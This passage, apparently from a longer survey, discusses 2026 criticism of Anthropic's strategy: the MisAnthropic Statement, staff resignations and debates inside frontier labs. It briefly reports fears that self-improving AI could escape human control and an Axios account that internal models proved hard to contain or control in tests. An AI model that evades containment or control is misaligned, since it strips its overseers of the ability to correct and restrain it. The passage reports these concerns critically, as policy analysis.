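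*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous CA23, criticises the company's plan more directly. CA23 thinks Anthropic is in effect racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 grants that this is one of very few complete plans anyone has, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects Anthropic's lead at that stage to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic could get the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei wants only if its rivals stopped as well.

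A drawback of Bengio's advice is that it would weaken opposition inside the lab. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers, and 300 of them think it should stop training stronger models. If 200 of those 300 leave, only 100 of the remaining 800 still think so, and the share of dissenters falls from 30% to 12.5% without anyone changing their mind. On the other hand, the lab might find it harder to do research with 200 fewer people, and those who left might be able to bring more pressure from outside.

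Whether careful people do good by working at a frontier lab depends largely on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls a company "great" if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and in that case having more careful people inside it should help. If the problems go well beyond those methods, he writes, things look grim for everyone. Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. He is sure only that anyone who tries has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

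### The MisAnthropic Statement

Soares had also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a much blunter attack on the company released a day earlier. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They say it uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

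The charge about the pledges is correct except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic announced its February rewrite and Kaplan and Karnofsky defended it in public. On racing, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organizers' complaint that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. That combination is uncomfortable, though the company had also paused some training that summer and asked for a collective slowdown.

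The charge about regulation is harder to settle, because it is partly about motive. Mowshowitz examined a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and found it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The heads of ControlAI and several PauseAI groups signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin's publication that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". He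 said they were united by alarm at a company that had convinced itself its own dominance was the greater good.

The signatories are too varied for the list to show that people increasingly agree with MIRI. They did not ask for a halt, and Verdon presumably wouldn't want one. Some run AI companies, and most of the famous ones are experts in fields other than alignment. Of the roughly 90 signatories shown on the website, Soares is the only one from MIRI, and none lists Redwood Research, METR or GovAI as an affiliation. The website shows only a small part of the full list, so this doesn't mean that people from those groups refused to sign.

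The Statement is better evidence of how far distrust of Anthropic has spread. In 2023, the people arguing over the company's first scaling policy were mostly AI safety specialists, some of whom thought the policy was the best thing any lab had done. Three years later, prominent lawyers, novelists and mathematicians signed a sentence calling the company reckless.

The Statement also lends some support to Alexander's fear in April that pessimists would attack the most safety-minded lab and leave the others alone. The organizers singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its own standards, but a reader could easily conclude that its competitors were safer, which MIRI does not believe.

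Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The company also pointed to its scaling policy, which it said sets out when to slow development. The policy does so in some cases, but Anthropic had removed its general promise to slow down seven months earlier.

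### Resignations and opinion inside the labs

The September criticism came from Jacob Coxon, the employee Amodei mentioned to Cooper. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Amodei told Cooper that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, but Soares notes that Coxon denied this almost immediately.

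City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Coxon as saying that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Zarkesh, who had a different job and left separately, describes the same reasoning. Two former employees are a small sample, and Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, but Carlsmith gave much the same reason for thinking the company did more good than harm.

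Hubinger, the former MIRI researcher who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. In September he said he personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. His estimate is far below the 90% that MIRI's research leaders expect if governments don't act, but it is about as high as the risk MIRI thinks should be enough to make a government stop AI development.

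People who believe the danger is enormous may stay at a lab, as Hubinger has, or leave, as Coxon did. A resignation is some evidence that the fear is sincere, because the person gave up a good job over it. It is much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because thoughtful people with access to the same information have chosen differently. Staying is also weak evidence about the danger, because those who stay may have better reasons for confidence than outsiders do, or may have talked themselves into it, as Zarkesh thinks he did.

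Reports about unreleased models are more informative, since staff have seen model behaviour that outsiders haven't. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models.

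"Many employees" is imprecise, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But they were describing test results they knew about, which a mathematician signing an open letter could not do. Some thought the problem was fixable and others thought training should stop, a division similar to the one in the public debate about MIRI since 2022.
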